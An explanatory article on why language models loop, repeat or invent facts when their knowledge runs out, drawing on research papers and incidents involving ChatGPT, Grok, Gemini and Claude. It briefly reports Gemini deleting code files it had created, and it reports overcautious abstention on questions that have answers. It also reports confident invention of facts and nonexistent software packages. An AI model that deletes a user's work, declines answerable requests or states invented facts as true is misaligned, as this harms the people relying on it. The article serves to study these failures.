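# How language models behave when they lose the thread while generating text

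## What does it mean for a language model to lose the thread?

A large language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, writes text one small piece at a time. It must produce another piece at every step, even when neither its training nor the text so far determines what should come next. A model loses the thread when it reaches such a step and keeps writing. It may then repeat itself, state invented facts, copy text from its training data or switch to another voice, and its writing can stay fluent throughout.

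*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) calls what a model produces in this position a fallback behaviour. One of the paper's prompts introduces a list of the 25 colours in the Olympic rings and ends with the number 1. The rings have only five colours, so after the fifth entry the model has nothing true to add, but the list still needs twenty more entries.

### Tokens and the context window

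The small pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. For Claude, Anthropic's model, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Text in other languages is often split into smaller tokens. For example, in *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook defines a language model as a model that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In their example, which uses a vocabulary of only four words, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and then applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by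 their total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

To generate text, the network computes a distribution over possible next tokens, a selection rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Once "all" is appended, "the" becomes the most likely next token, with probability 0.77. No step revises earlier tokens. The model receives its own earlier output as tokens like any others, so a wrong date it wrote twenty lines ago is as much a part of the input as a correct one.

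The context window is the amount of text a model can refer back to while it writes. It is separate from what the model learned in training, which is stored in the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Windows have become very large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens per request.

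A language model uses attention to connect each position to earlier text. Many attention heads work in parallel, and each one gives every earlier token a weight and carries information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position. Some heads link a verb's object to the verb, as Jurafsky and Martin illustrate, and others link a mention of a person to an earlier mention of the same person. Through attention, a sentence the model wrote can affect the next token as strongly as the user's question does.

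### Entropy, greedy decoding and temperature

Sometimes one continuation is nearly certain and sometimes hundreds are plausible. Entropy puts a number on the difference:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, p is the probability of each, and the result is in bits. Four equally likely tokens contribute 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits each, for a total of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, close to zero, the value for complete certainty. The "So long and thanks for" distribution has an entropy of roughly 1.75 bits.

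Most steps in real output are near the bottom of this scale. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that Alibaba's model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from a US mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The paper's formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but if it is the natural logarithm, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, about the uncertainty of a coin toss.

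A distribution still leaves the choice of token to a selection rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature reshapes them beforehand by dividing every logit by the same number. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Temperature changes the odds as follows:

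| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.86 bits |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 bits |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 bits |

As the temperature approaches zero, Canberra's probability approaches one, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the three cities. If the model had ranked Sydney first, a low temperature would have produced the wrong answer more reliably. Neither greedy decoding nor unmodified sampling works well for ordinary prose. Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy output as generic and often repetitive, while unmodified sampling picks odd, improbable tokens often enough to produce weird sentences.

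Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical output in commercial services, as Anthropic warns its customers. Anthropic also tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests to Claude Fable 5.2.

### Base models, assistants and reasoning models

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and training adjusts its weights slightly after each wrong prediction. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, it may well continue with a request for a cake recipe, since some texts are lists of requests.

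Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as starting with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to instructions. Next is preference alignment, in which people or another model choose the better of two responses, and training makes the chosen kind more probable. A further stage rewards the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This stage produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic says that this thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and that the model itself determines how much of it to do.

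It can take surprisingly little to make a base model behave like an assistant. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) used three handwritten rules to adjust the next-token probabilities of Meta's base model Llama-2-7B, without changing its weights. One rule made ending the response steadily more likely as it grew longer, another penalised tokens already used, and the third shifted the probabilities of fifteen words. An automated judge compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The plain base model won 2.4% of the comparisons, and the base model with the rules won 24.4%. Without the rule about ending, the figure fell to 10.4%, a larger drop than from removing either of the other rules. This suggests that much of an assistant's apparent competence depends on finishing at the right moment, although Llama-2-7B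 is an old and small model.

### Why a model does not stop by default

The softmax probabilities sum to one at every step, so there is always a token to select, whether by taking the most probable one or by sampling. One of the options is a special end-of-sequence token, and the model keeps generating text until the selection rule picks it. *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines a non-terminating sequence as one in which the end-of-sequence token never appears.

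Under greedy decoding, a model stops when the end token scores higher than every other token. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) expresses this as a margin, the end token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens, and tracks it in small recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current assistants. The networks had to copy a sequence a given number of times. Changing only that number moved the point at which the margin turned positive, while the stored sequence stayed the same. The networks had learned when to stop separately from what to write.

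Models can learn to stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes earlier work on translation systems that gave too much probability to short outputs and stopped too early. It also describes image-captioning models that were trained on long captions and kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture. Ivgi and colleagues observed that base models can rarely write anything shorter than the texts they were trained on, whereas instruction-tuned models end early more readily.

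If the model never produces an end token, the program cuts off the output at a maximum number of tokens. Anthropic's service then gives the reply the stop reason "max_tokens". Thinking counts towards the limit, so, as Anthropic notes, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 with a low limit can reach it before the model writes any text for the reader.

A model also generates "I don't know" one token at a time, so the phrase appears only if its first token is selected over the alternatives. After a list of the five colours of the Olympic rings and the characters "6.", another colour name is a more natural continuation, because numbered lists seldom stop after a bare number.

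### Missing knowledge, high entropy and broken output

A language model can lack the knowledge it needs, spread probability across many possible next tokens, or produce visibly defective text. Each can occur without the others, though people often treat them as one condition.

Uncertainty caused by missing knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more information would reduce it. More information doesn't reduce all uncertainty, though. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no amount of extra training text would help a model predict a fair coin flip with better than 50% accuracy. Language adds another source of spread that isn't caused by missing knowledge. In an example from *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a model that has learned an answer may still divide its probability among several correct ways to phrase it.

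High entropy at a single token is therefore weak evidence that a model is lost. In the Qwen3-8B data, the tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "however", "wait", "thus" and "suppose", where an argument can go in several directions. Wang and colleagues treat these tokens as forks in the reasoning and tested this by changing the temperature only at high-entropy positions. Lowering it there hurt scores clearly more than lowering it at all other positions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found, however, that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served to plan the solution, and that most of the rest reflected only variation in wording. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) reviews the field and finds no consensus on whether such tokens mark real forks or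 uncertainty in the model.

More importantly here, a model can lack the knowledge and still show low entropy, because a fallback soon looks certain once it is under way. Ivgi and colleagues caution that internal uncertainty may never reach the logits, since the fallback's tokens can receive high scores once the network has settled on it. Repetition is the extreme example. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) measured entropy dropping towards zero when a loop begins.

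Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separated knowledge from certainty using trivia questions and three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it consistently answered the direct question correctly, then looked for other wordings of the prompt that led it to give a false answer. As a check, they altered the model's internal activations to steer it towards the truth. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors where the model knew the fact and less than 8% where it didn't, so the two kinds of error seem to differ inside the model. Between 9% and 43% of the errors made despite knowledge came with high certainty, so certainty did not reliably track knowledge.

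On average, per-token entropy carries some information about whether an answer is correct. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report an AUC of 0.757 for it across four model families. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, and guessing gives 0.5. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.28 to 0.36, worse than guessing. For citations the entropy signal reversed, with invented references having lower entropy than real ones. A second model can catch some of the errors that the first model's own measures miss. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, even among the 5% of answers with the least spread by a model's own measure, other models disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the correct ones.

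Output is broken when the text itself is defective, as when it repeats one sentence forty times or strings together unrelated words. A model can produce such text without having lost any knowledge. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature at the low-entropy positions, Qwen3-8B could produce nonsense, although its weights had not changed. Missing knowledge, however, often leaves no visible mark in the text. Mason and Anand imagine a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded on mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to give the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it does not. The question is worded the same in both cases, so a model with nothing else to go on gives the same mixture of responses, and the two honest responses cannot both get more than half the probability. In practice, training usually leaves some trace of whether a researcher exists.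 Where it leaves none, a reader cannot tell from a fluent paragraph about the study whether the study exists.

### The behaviours

Repetition is the easiest fallback to see. A model may repeat the same words, but before that it may restate the same idea in new words, which is harder to notice. A model may also invent plausible falsehoods, which the literature mostly calls hallucination. Ivgi and colleagues regard both behaviors as responses to missing knowledge, and in their experiments stronger models repeated less and invented more.

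Recitation is copying passages from the training data. Whether it belongs in the family is less certain, because Ivgi and colleagues looked for it in their tests and found none, while earlier work had produced it with unusual inputs. In a change of character, the text stops sounding like the trained assistant and continues as some other speaker or kind of document.

Simhi and colleagues cite work on "snowballing", in which a model's first wrong answer leads it into increasingly elaborate false explanations, even when it has the knowledge to contradict them. Once the mistake is in the context, the model conditions every later token on it.

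## What do these failures look like in products people use?

An assistant such as ChatGPT consists of a model and the software that serves it. The software runs the network's calculations on specialised chips, applies sampling settings such as temperature and sends the text to the user. Either part can cause broken output. If the software computes the wrong numbers, the weights are still sound, and engineers may be able to fix the problem within hours. If the weights make the bad output likely, the failure can return on any server that runs the model until the developer retrains it or works around the problem.

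### Gibberish from ChatGPT and Grok

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started giving some users nonsense. One of them, quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses*, said that replies would start normally and then "devolve into nonsense". According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), the company began investigating at 23:40, identified the problem seven minutes later and had ChatGPT operating normally by 07:14 the next morning.

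The cause was an optimisation that OpenAI had introduced that day. A model handles tokens as numbers, and OpenAI explained that a bug in the step that chooses those numbers made them slightly wrong. This happened because the inference kernels, small programs that each perform one kind of calculation on a graphics chip, gave incorrect results on some configurations of these chips. Each wrong token then became part of the context for the next one, which may be why replies started well and got worse.

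A badly chosen sampling setting could produce similar text even when every calculation is correct, as the temperature experiment with Qwen3-8B showed. A commenter on *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, a question on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the 2024 bug might have acted like a higher temperature. That may describe the bug's effect, but OpenAI blamed faulty calculations, and no developer who explained an incident in this section blamed a sampling setting.

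Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a similar breakdown in August 2026. A user who asked for a PDF got several paragraphs of unrelated words. Another typed "balls" and received a reply beginning "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) says the first reports came on 19 August and involved a version called Grok Lite. It mentions none involving Grok on the social network X. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. The news site TechCrunch couldn't reproduce the fault.

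The only explanation on record is that the replies were a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar presents this as a company statement. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (2026) attributes it to the official Grok account, which was answering a complaint, and regards it as the chatbot's own output. If Gizmodo is right, the explanation is very weak evidence of the cause, because a chatbot has no access to data about the servers it runs on. The replies do fit a serving fault, since they consisted of ordinary words in no grammatical order, answered unrelated requests, and apparently came from one version of the product. But neither report includes a diagnosis from xAI's engineers, so the cause is unknown.

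### The seahorse emoji, step by step

In 2025, people found that asking ChatGPT for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, could set off a long string of wrong emoji, apologies and new attempts. In one exchange that a user posted, GPT-5 printed a unicorn, a dragon, a merperson, a shrimp and a horse, retracted each one, then printed a jellyfish as its final answer. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* also lists Claude and Gemini as affected.

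The model's first mistake is to answer yes when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who suggests two possible reasons. The model may have picked up the mistake from its training data, which reflects many people's false belief that the emoji exists, or it may be generalising from the many other sea creatures in Unicode, the standard that defines emoji. A proposal to add a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

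After saying yes, the model has to print the emoji. According to an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, before the network outputs a token, it builds an internal state, a long list of numbers that should resemble that token's vector. For a seahorse emoji, this state is roughly the sum of "seahorse" and "emoji". The final layer then compares the state with the vector of every token in the vocabulary by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The total, called the dot product, is the token's logit.

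A made-up example with only three numbers shows why this goes wrong. The first number stands for "is an emoji", the second for "lives in the sea" and the third for "is like a horse", so the internal state for a seahorse emoji is (1, 1, 1).

| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.42 |
| Horse emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.42 |
| Pizza emoji | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.16 |

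A seahorse emoji would have had a logit of 3, easily the highest. Without it, the softmax function divides all the probability among the tokens that do exist, and the model most likely prints a fish or a horse. Nothing in this calculation indicates that the best match was missing. Real networks use thousands of numbers, and one emoji may take several tokens, but the principle is the same.

At the next step, the fish emoji is part of the input. The model's training data contained many fish emoji, so it identifies this one correctly, and a phrase such as "wait, that's a fish" becomes a likely continuation. The error can't influence what the model writes until this point because the model chooses each token at the end of a step.

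The correction doesn't remove the model's false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. The context still contains a request for the emoji and a promise to supply it. After "here is the real one", the model's internal state is much the same as before, so it picks another neighbouring emoji and the cycle repeats. The model can break the cycle by giving up the belief and saying that no seahorse emoji exists. ChatGPT eventually gave that answer in heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*.

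A model usually leaves an ordinary invented fact uncorrected because it has nothing to check the fact against. Here, the model can easily recognise each wrong emoji once it has written it, but it has no way to produce a correct one.

When heise online asked Gemini and Meta AI the question, both answered correctly, and both had information about a blog post on the phenomenon. A correct answer today is therefore weak evidence that a developer has fixed the underlying weakness, since the model may be drawing on text about this emoji.

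### Answer thrashing in Claude

Anthropic has documented a failure similar to the emoji one, which it calls "answer thrashing". The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's testing, describes cases during training in which the model went back and forth between two answers. One problem asked for the area of a triangle. The model correctly calculated 24 square centimetres but then wrote 48. It noted the slip, recalculated, got 24 and wrote 48 again. After several rounds it wrote "I think a demon has possessed me", derived 24 once more and submitted 48 as its final answer.

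The answer key used in training was wrong. It listed 48, so training rewarded the model for writing 48, and the model memorised that answer even though its step-by-step reasoning led to 24. Anthropic's researchers looked for this conflict inside the network with an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. They found a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model was reading the question, before it did any arithmetic. A second tool, which translates internal activity into words, described the problem as a classic one whose standard answer is 48.

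Two months later, Anthropic broadened the explanation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. That model also thrashed over variable names in code, where there was no answer key, which suggests that any memorised sequence can cause the behaviour. The model recovered in most cases, but occasionally it stopped and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items.

In both the emoji case and answer thrashing, the model prints something other than what its own text implies should come next, and it keeps doing so after identifying the error. The emoji case occurs because the vocabulary has no seahorse token, whereas in answer thrashing the token for 24 is available but the model prints a memorised answer instead.

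Anthropic also tracked internal representations of emotions across 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong output, stayed high and fell back when the model recovered. Engineers might be able to use this pattern as a warning signal, whatever it implies about experience. But such activity isn't specific to thrashing. In Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, including many long chains of thought with no sign of distress in the text.

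Anthropic saw answer thrashing in training but did not see this kind of distressed behaviour in ordinary use during a pilot deployment of Opus 4.6.

### Loops in Gemini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6

Google's Gemini had a more public version of the problem in the summer of 2025. In June, an X user posted a screenshot in which Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted. It then deleted the code files it had created, according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a "failure"* (2025). PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) describes another case, in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a programming bug. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and finally "all possible and impossible universes", then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

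Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug" on 7 August and said the company was working on a fix, but he didn't give a cause. The text suggests a learned behaviour, because it was grammatical, escalated in an orderly way and responded to a real failure in the task, whereas the ChatGPT fault of 2024 scrambled the words themselves. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, where repeated failure at a task strengthened the model's internal representations of desperation and frustration, often alongside repetitive loops in its reasoning.

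Gemini's loops have continued. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google AI Studio enters recursive Thinking loops*, a user reports two cases from May and June 2026, both when asking the model in Japanese to interpret texts. In the second, the user turned on web search after the loop had begun, but the model didn't recover.

In 2026, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, got stuck on one name when a user, lmccall, asked it to recommend software for drawing dependency graphs, which show how the parts of a program rely on one another. lmccall described the exchange in *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The model suggested a tool called Repotoire and then tried to name a second one. It wrote nineteen entries beginning with "Repotoire", with remarks such as "still duplicate" and "stop looping" among them, before it reached a different tool, Depwire. It described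 Depwire in several sensible lines, but under the next heading it immediately returned to Repotoire and never named another tool.

A forum user guessed that the model had latched onto a token and was trying to correct itself mid-answer, and that smaller models are more prone to this. The user recommended asking for a fixed number of items and forbidding comments about corrections. OpenAI did not diagnose the case in the thread. The transcript looks a lot like answer thrashing. One possible clue is that the model's output mentions a confusion between Repotoire and another name, Repowise. If Repowise was the intended second entry, the model could have started with the four letters the names share and then produced the more probable ending each time, though this is a guess from a single transcript.

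The clearest example comes from Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a user of its command-line version (build dated 14 April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 filled its thinking with about a thousand tokens of the word "are" during a long session. Unlike GPT-5.4-mini, the model made no visible attempt to correct itself. Someone replied in the thread that this was a known issue that had occurred before with DeepSeek and Codex models, and advised the user to stop the request and run it again.

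Other companies' models loop in the same way, which suggests that language models commonly acquire this tendency in training. But all the cases in that reply passed through Cursor, so its software could also have contributed. Separating the two explanations would require a controlled comparison that runs the same weights on the same input, using serving software known to work. For a closed model such as Opus 4.6, only the developer or a company it has licensed to run the model can do this, since users see little besides the text.

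### How often it happens

A genuine transcript proves that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. People post the strange replies and not the thousands of normal ones, so nobody outside the company knows how many requests went well. Even a failure that a prompt reliably causes can matter little in ordinary use. For example, asking about a seahorse emoji may have confused ChatGPT nearly every time in 2025, but few people need that emoji.

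Developers can count these failures and have published a few figures. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the looping bug affected "less than 1 percent of Gemini traffic" and that updates to address it had already gone out, according to Windows Central's *Google Gemini calls itself a disgrace to coders* (2025). That figure is only an upper limit, so a million requests could include anywhere from zero to almost 10,000 failures.

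Anthropic gives a more precise number for answer thrashing, on the order of 0.01% of transcripts, and says it was around 70% less frequent in training Claude Mythos Preview than in training Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was roughly 0.03%.

These figures don't show that Claude loops less than Gemini, because Google counted product traffic and Anthropic counted training transcripts, where the model practises on difficult problems, sometimes with wrong answer keys. The behaviours also differ. A thousand repetitions of "are" would probably not count as answer thrashing, since the model never tries to say anything else. Anthropic's system cards for the two models give no rate for such loops.

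## What do models produce when their knowledge runs out?

For years, researchers studied repetition, formulaic text and invented facts as separate faults. Ivgi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these faults belong on one scale, from repetition in the weakest models to invention in stronger ones. But the models they tested are now old, and newer models more often respond with "I don't know," which the older ones rarely did.

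### The experiment

The researchers needed tasks where a model was certain to run out of correct answers. They assembled 95 trivia questions with short, well-known answer lists and asked for 25 answers to each, as in the Olympic rings prompt. They took another 100 list questions from an existing dataset based on Wikipedia, then made a second version of these with fictitious subjects, which had no correct answers. One prompt starts a list of 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, a made-up artist. The models also wrote biographies of 125 people, 25 from each of five levels of fame.

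A program split each list into items and compared them with the known answers. It counted an item as correct if the wording was close enough to a known answer, as repeated if the item had already appeared, and as invented otherwise. The invented items therefore include real things that don't belong on the list. For the biographies, ChatGPT 3.5 broke the text into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

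The main comparison used Pythia, a family of eight base models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their developers trained all eight on the same data in the same way, so differences between them mostly reflect size. The study also covered OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, several instruction-tuned versions, and copies of Pythia and OLMo saved partway through training. Most tests used greedy decoding.

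### Weaker models repeated, stronger models invented

Larger Pythia models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also invented more answers. On questions about fictitious subjects, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the models declined to answer.

Longer training had a similar effect. After two to four billion tokens of training, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mainly repeated facts. With more training, it repeated less and gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction-tuned models also repeated less and invented more, on average, than their base models.

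The fixed list length explains part of this pattern. A model that has to fill 25 places, knows ten answers and stops repeating itself has to invent the other 15. Ivgi and colleagues therefore ran the trivia questions again without asking for a specific number of items. Larger Pythia models still repeated less (9.7 items per list, down from 16.4) and invented more (6.2, up from 2.9). The fixed length therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but base models seldom end a text by themselves, so they may have kept adding items even without a set number to reach.

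### The order within one output

The same order appeared within single outputs. One model received a prompt for 25 planets in our solar system and wrote the following:

| Items | What the model wrote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Mercury to Neptune | Correct |
| 9–13 | Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta, Juno | Invented |
| 14–25 | Vesta, Ceres, Pallas and Juno, several times each | Repeated |

After item 25, the model wrote the prompt again, started over with Mercury and kept repeating itself indefinitely. Its wrong answers were close to the right ones, since Pluto was officially a planet until 2006 and astronomers counted the other four bodies as planets in the early nineteenth century. A model that followed the same order when listing the colours of the Olympic rings would give the five real colours, then colours such as purple that aren't in the rings, then colours already on the list.

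Ivgi and colleagues place patterned text, which they call degenerate text, between invention and exact repetition. For example, Llama 3 8B began a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky with correct statements about her films and marriage, then invented names for her parents and brothers. Next it listed her films again in slightly different sentences, and finally repeated whole passages word for word.

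The researchers measured this decline by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its total number of tokens. Wikipedia articles of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens.

The paper scores each list by the share of steps from one item to the next that keep to the expected order. A step is orderly if the label stays the same or moves down from correct to invented to repeated. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, apparently by mistake.) All 24 steps in the planets list are orderly, so it scores 1, while random shuffles of the same labels would average about 0.67. For every model and dataset tested, the real lists scored higher than shuffled ones, and the probability that chance alone would produce the difference was below 10⁻⁸.

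That test overstates the evidence. An item can only count as repeated after it has appeared once, so repeats tend to come late in any list, even one made by drawing names from a hat with replacement. Shuffling the labels ignores this. This scoring rule doesn't explain why correct answers came before invented ones, so that part of the order is better evidence about the models.

### Random sampling and attempts to teach abstention

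Ivgi and colleagues generated five outputs per trivia question with the largest Pythia model at each of several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less, but it invented more answers and gave fewer correct ones. Random sampling can therefore replace obvious repetition with invented answers that a reader is less likely to notice. It can also miss correct answers that greedy decoding would find. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always selects it, but sampling at temperature 1 picks a different token 49% of the time.

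The researchers also tried to teach base models to abstain by showing them three short lists that ended when the answers ran out. A list of the moons of Mars, for instance, stopped after Phobos and Deimos, and a new list followed. Pythia and OLMo models stopped slightly more often but still invented over seven items per list on average. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 were a partial exception, often switching to a new topic and in some cases leaving an average of 20 of the 25 places empty. The share of inventions still grew with model size. When a model changed the subject, it usually began another list of the same kind, and the researchers found no memorized text.

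When instructed to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they couldn't recall any more, nearly all of the instruction-tuned models tested invented more facts than they had without that instruction.

### Does a model register that it has no answer?

Ivgi and colleagues inferred uncertainty from the task rather than measuring it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured a closer proxy for it in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each reply began, they took the highest logit among tokens that could start an answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that could start an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

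The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. A small set of network components, about 5% in the typical model, had the most influence on the choice. Components in earlier layers made answering more likely, and those in later layers made it less likely, but often by too little to change the result.

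*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models. Their internal states distinguished solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but the models often didn't abstain. These results support the assumption that missing knowledge usually affects the network's internal state. They also suggest that many made-up answers are avoidable, since the model often has some of the information it would need to decline to answer.

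### How often current models invent

Frontier models have improved a lot at this since 2025. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The score is positive when a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones, and declining to answer carries no penalty. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though this version of the test left out questions that had become too easy.

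A model that knows more still doesn't necessarily invent less. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly two-thirds of those it failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reports an equivalent figure of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon knew less than Claude Fable 5.1 but declined to answer far more often when it didn't know.

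Small models can also decline to answer. Of the questions that MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 1%, the lowest rate in an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. *KGHaluBench* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. The Llama model invented descriptions for 30% of them and the Gemma model for 59%, because the Llama model abstained more. The drawback of abstaining is that more questions go unanswered. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

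Language models are more likely to treat an invented term as real when a question presupposes that it exists, as asking what it means does. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built over 60,000 nonexistent terms and names from parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Six widely used open models treated 16% of them as real when asked whether they existed, and 33% when asked what they meant. The models' abstention rates on invented concepts correlated strongly (0.76) with their rates on rare real ones, so the test is probably informative about ordinary questions on obscure subjects too.

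Models show the same weakness on programming requests. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that no program could satisfy. The models gave made-up or impossible solutions 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. Most of the remaining replies were legitimate, such as correcting a misspelled package name. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip for a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models answered that request as if the package existed. An attacker could register such a name and wait for developers to install the package.

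These models declined selectively. On similar requests that did have solutions, Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses. In PhantomBench, by contrast, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

### Do stronger models still invent more?

Comparisons within one model family most closely match the Pythia experiment, because the models usually differ less in other ways. One recent example is the Apertus family of open models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes results from a test in which models have to explain businesses, events and products that another language model made up. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduced the test, counts any information a model gives about these made-up things as invention. The table shows how often models of different sizes invented an answer. The tests differ, so the percentages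 are comparable only within a row.

| Models | Test | Smaller | Larger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, under 1B and above | Lists about fictitious subjects | about 15% | over 30% | Ivgi and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Where an invented event or other named thing is from | 4% | 36% | Jung and Gonen |
| Qwen 3, 1.7B and 14B | Same | 33% | 16% | Jung and Gonen |
| Qwen 3, 14B and 32B | Same | 16% | 43% | Jung and Gonen |
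| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | Impossible programming requests | 46% | 46% | Dasu and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B and 70B | Invented businesses, events and products | 13% | 12% | *Apertus 1.5* |

Depending on the model family, larger models may invent information more often than smaller ones, less often, or about as often. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, across 20 datasets, that Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. The 2024 result therefore isn't a general rule about larger models.

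How often models make things up also depends on the kind of knowledge they lack. In the programming study, models of 7 billion parameters or fewer gave made-up solutions to 84% of theoretically impossible requests, while models of at least 80 billion did so for 32%. For requests involving packages and features that sounded real but didn't exist, the rate fell less, from 88% to 61%. The small models were also the oldest, so some of the improvement may come from age rather than size. A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of request is that a model can learn from textbooks that no program solves a certain problem, whereas people seldom write that a particular package was never published.

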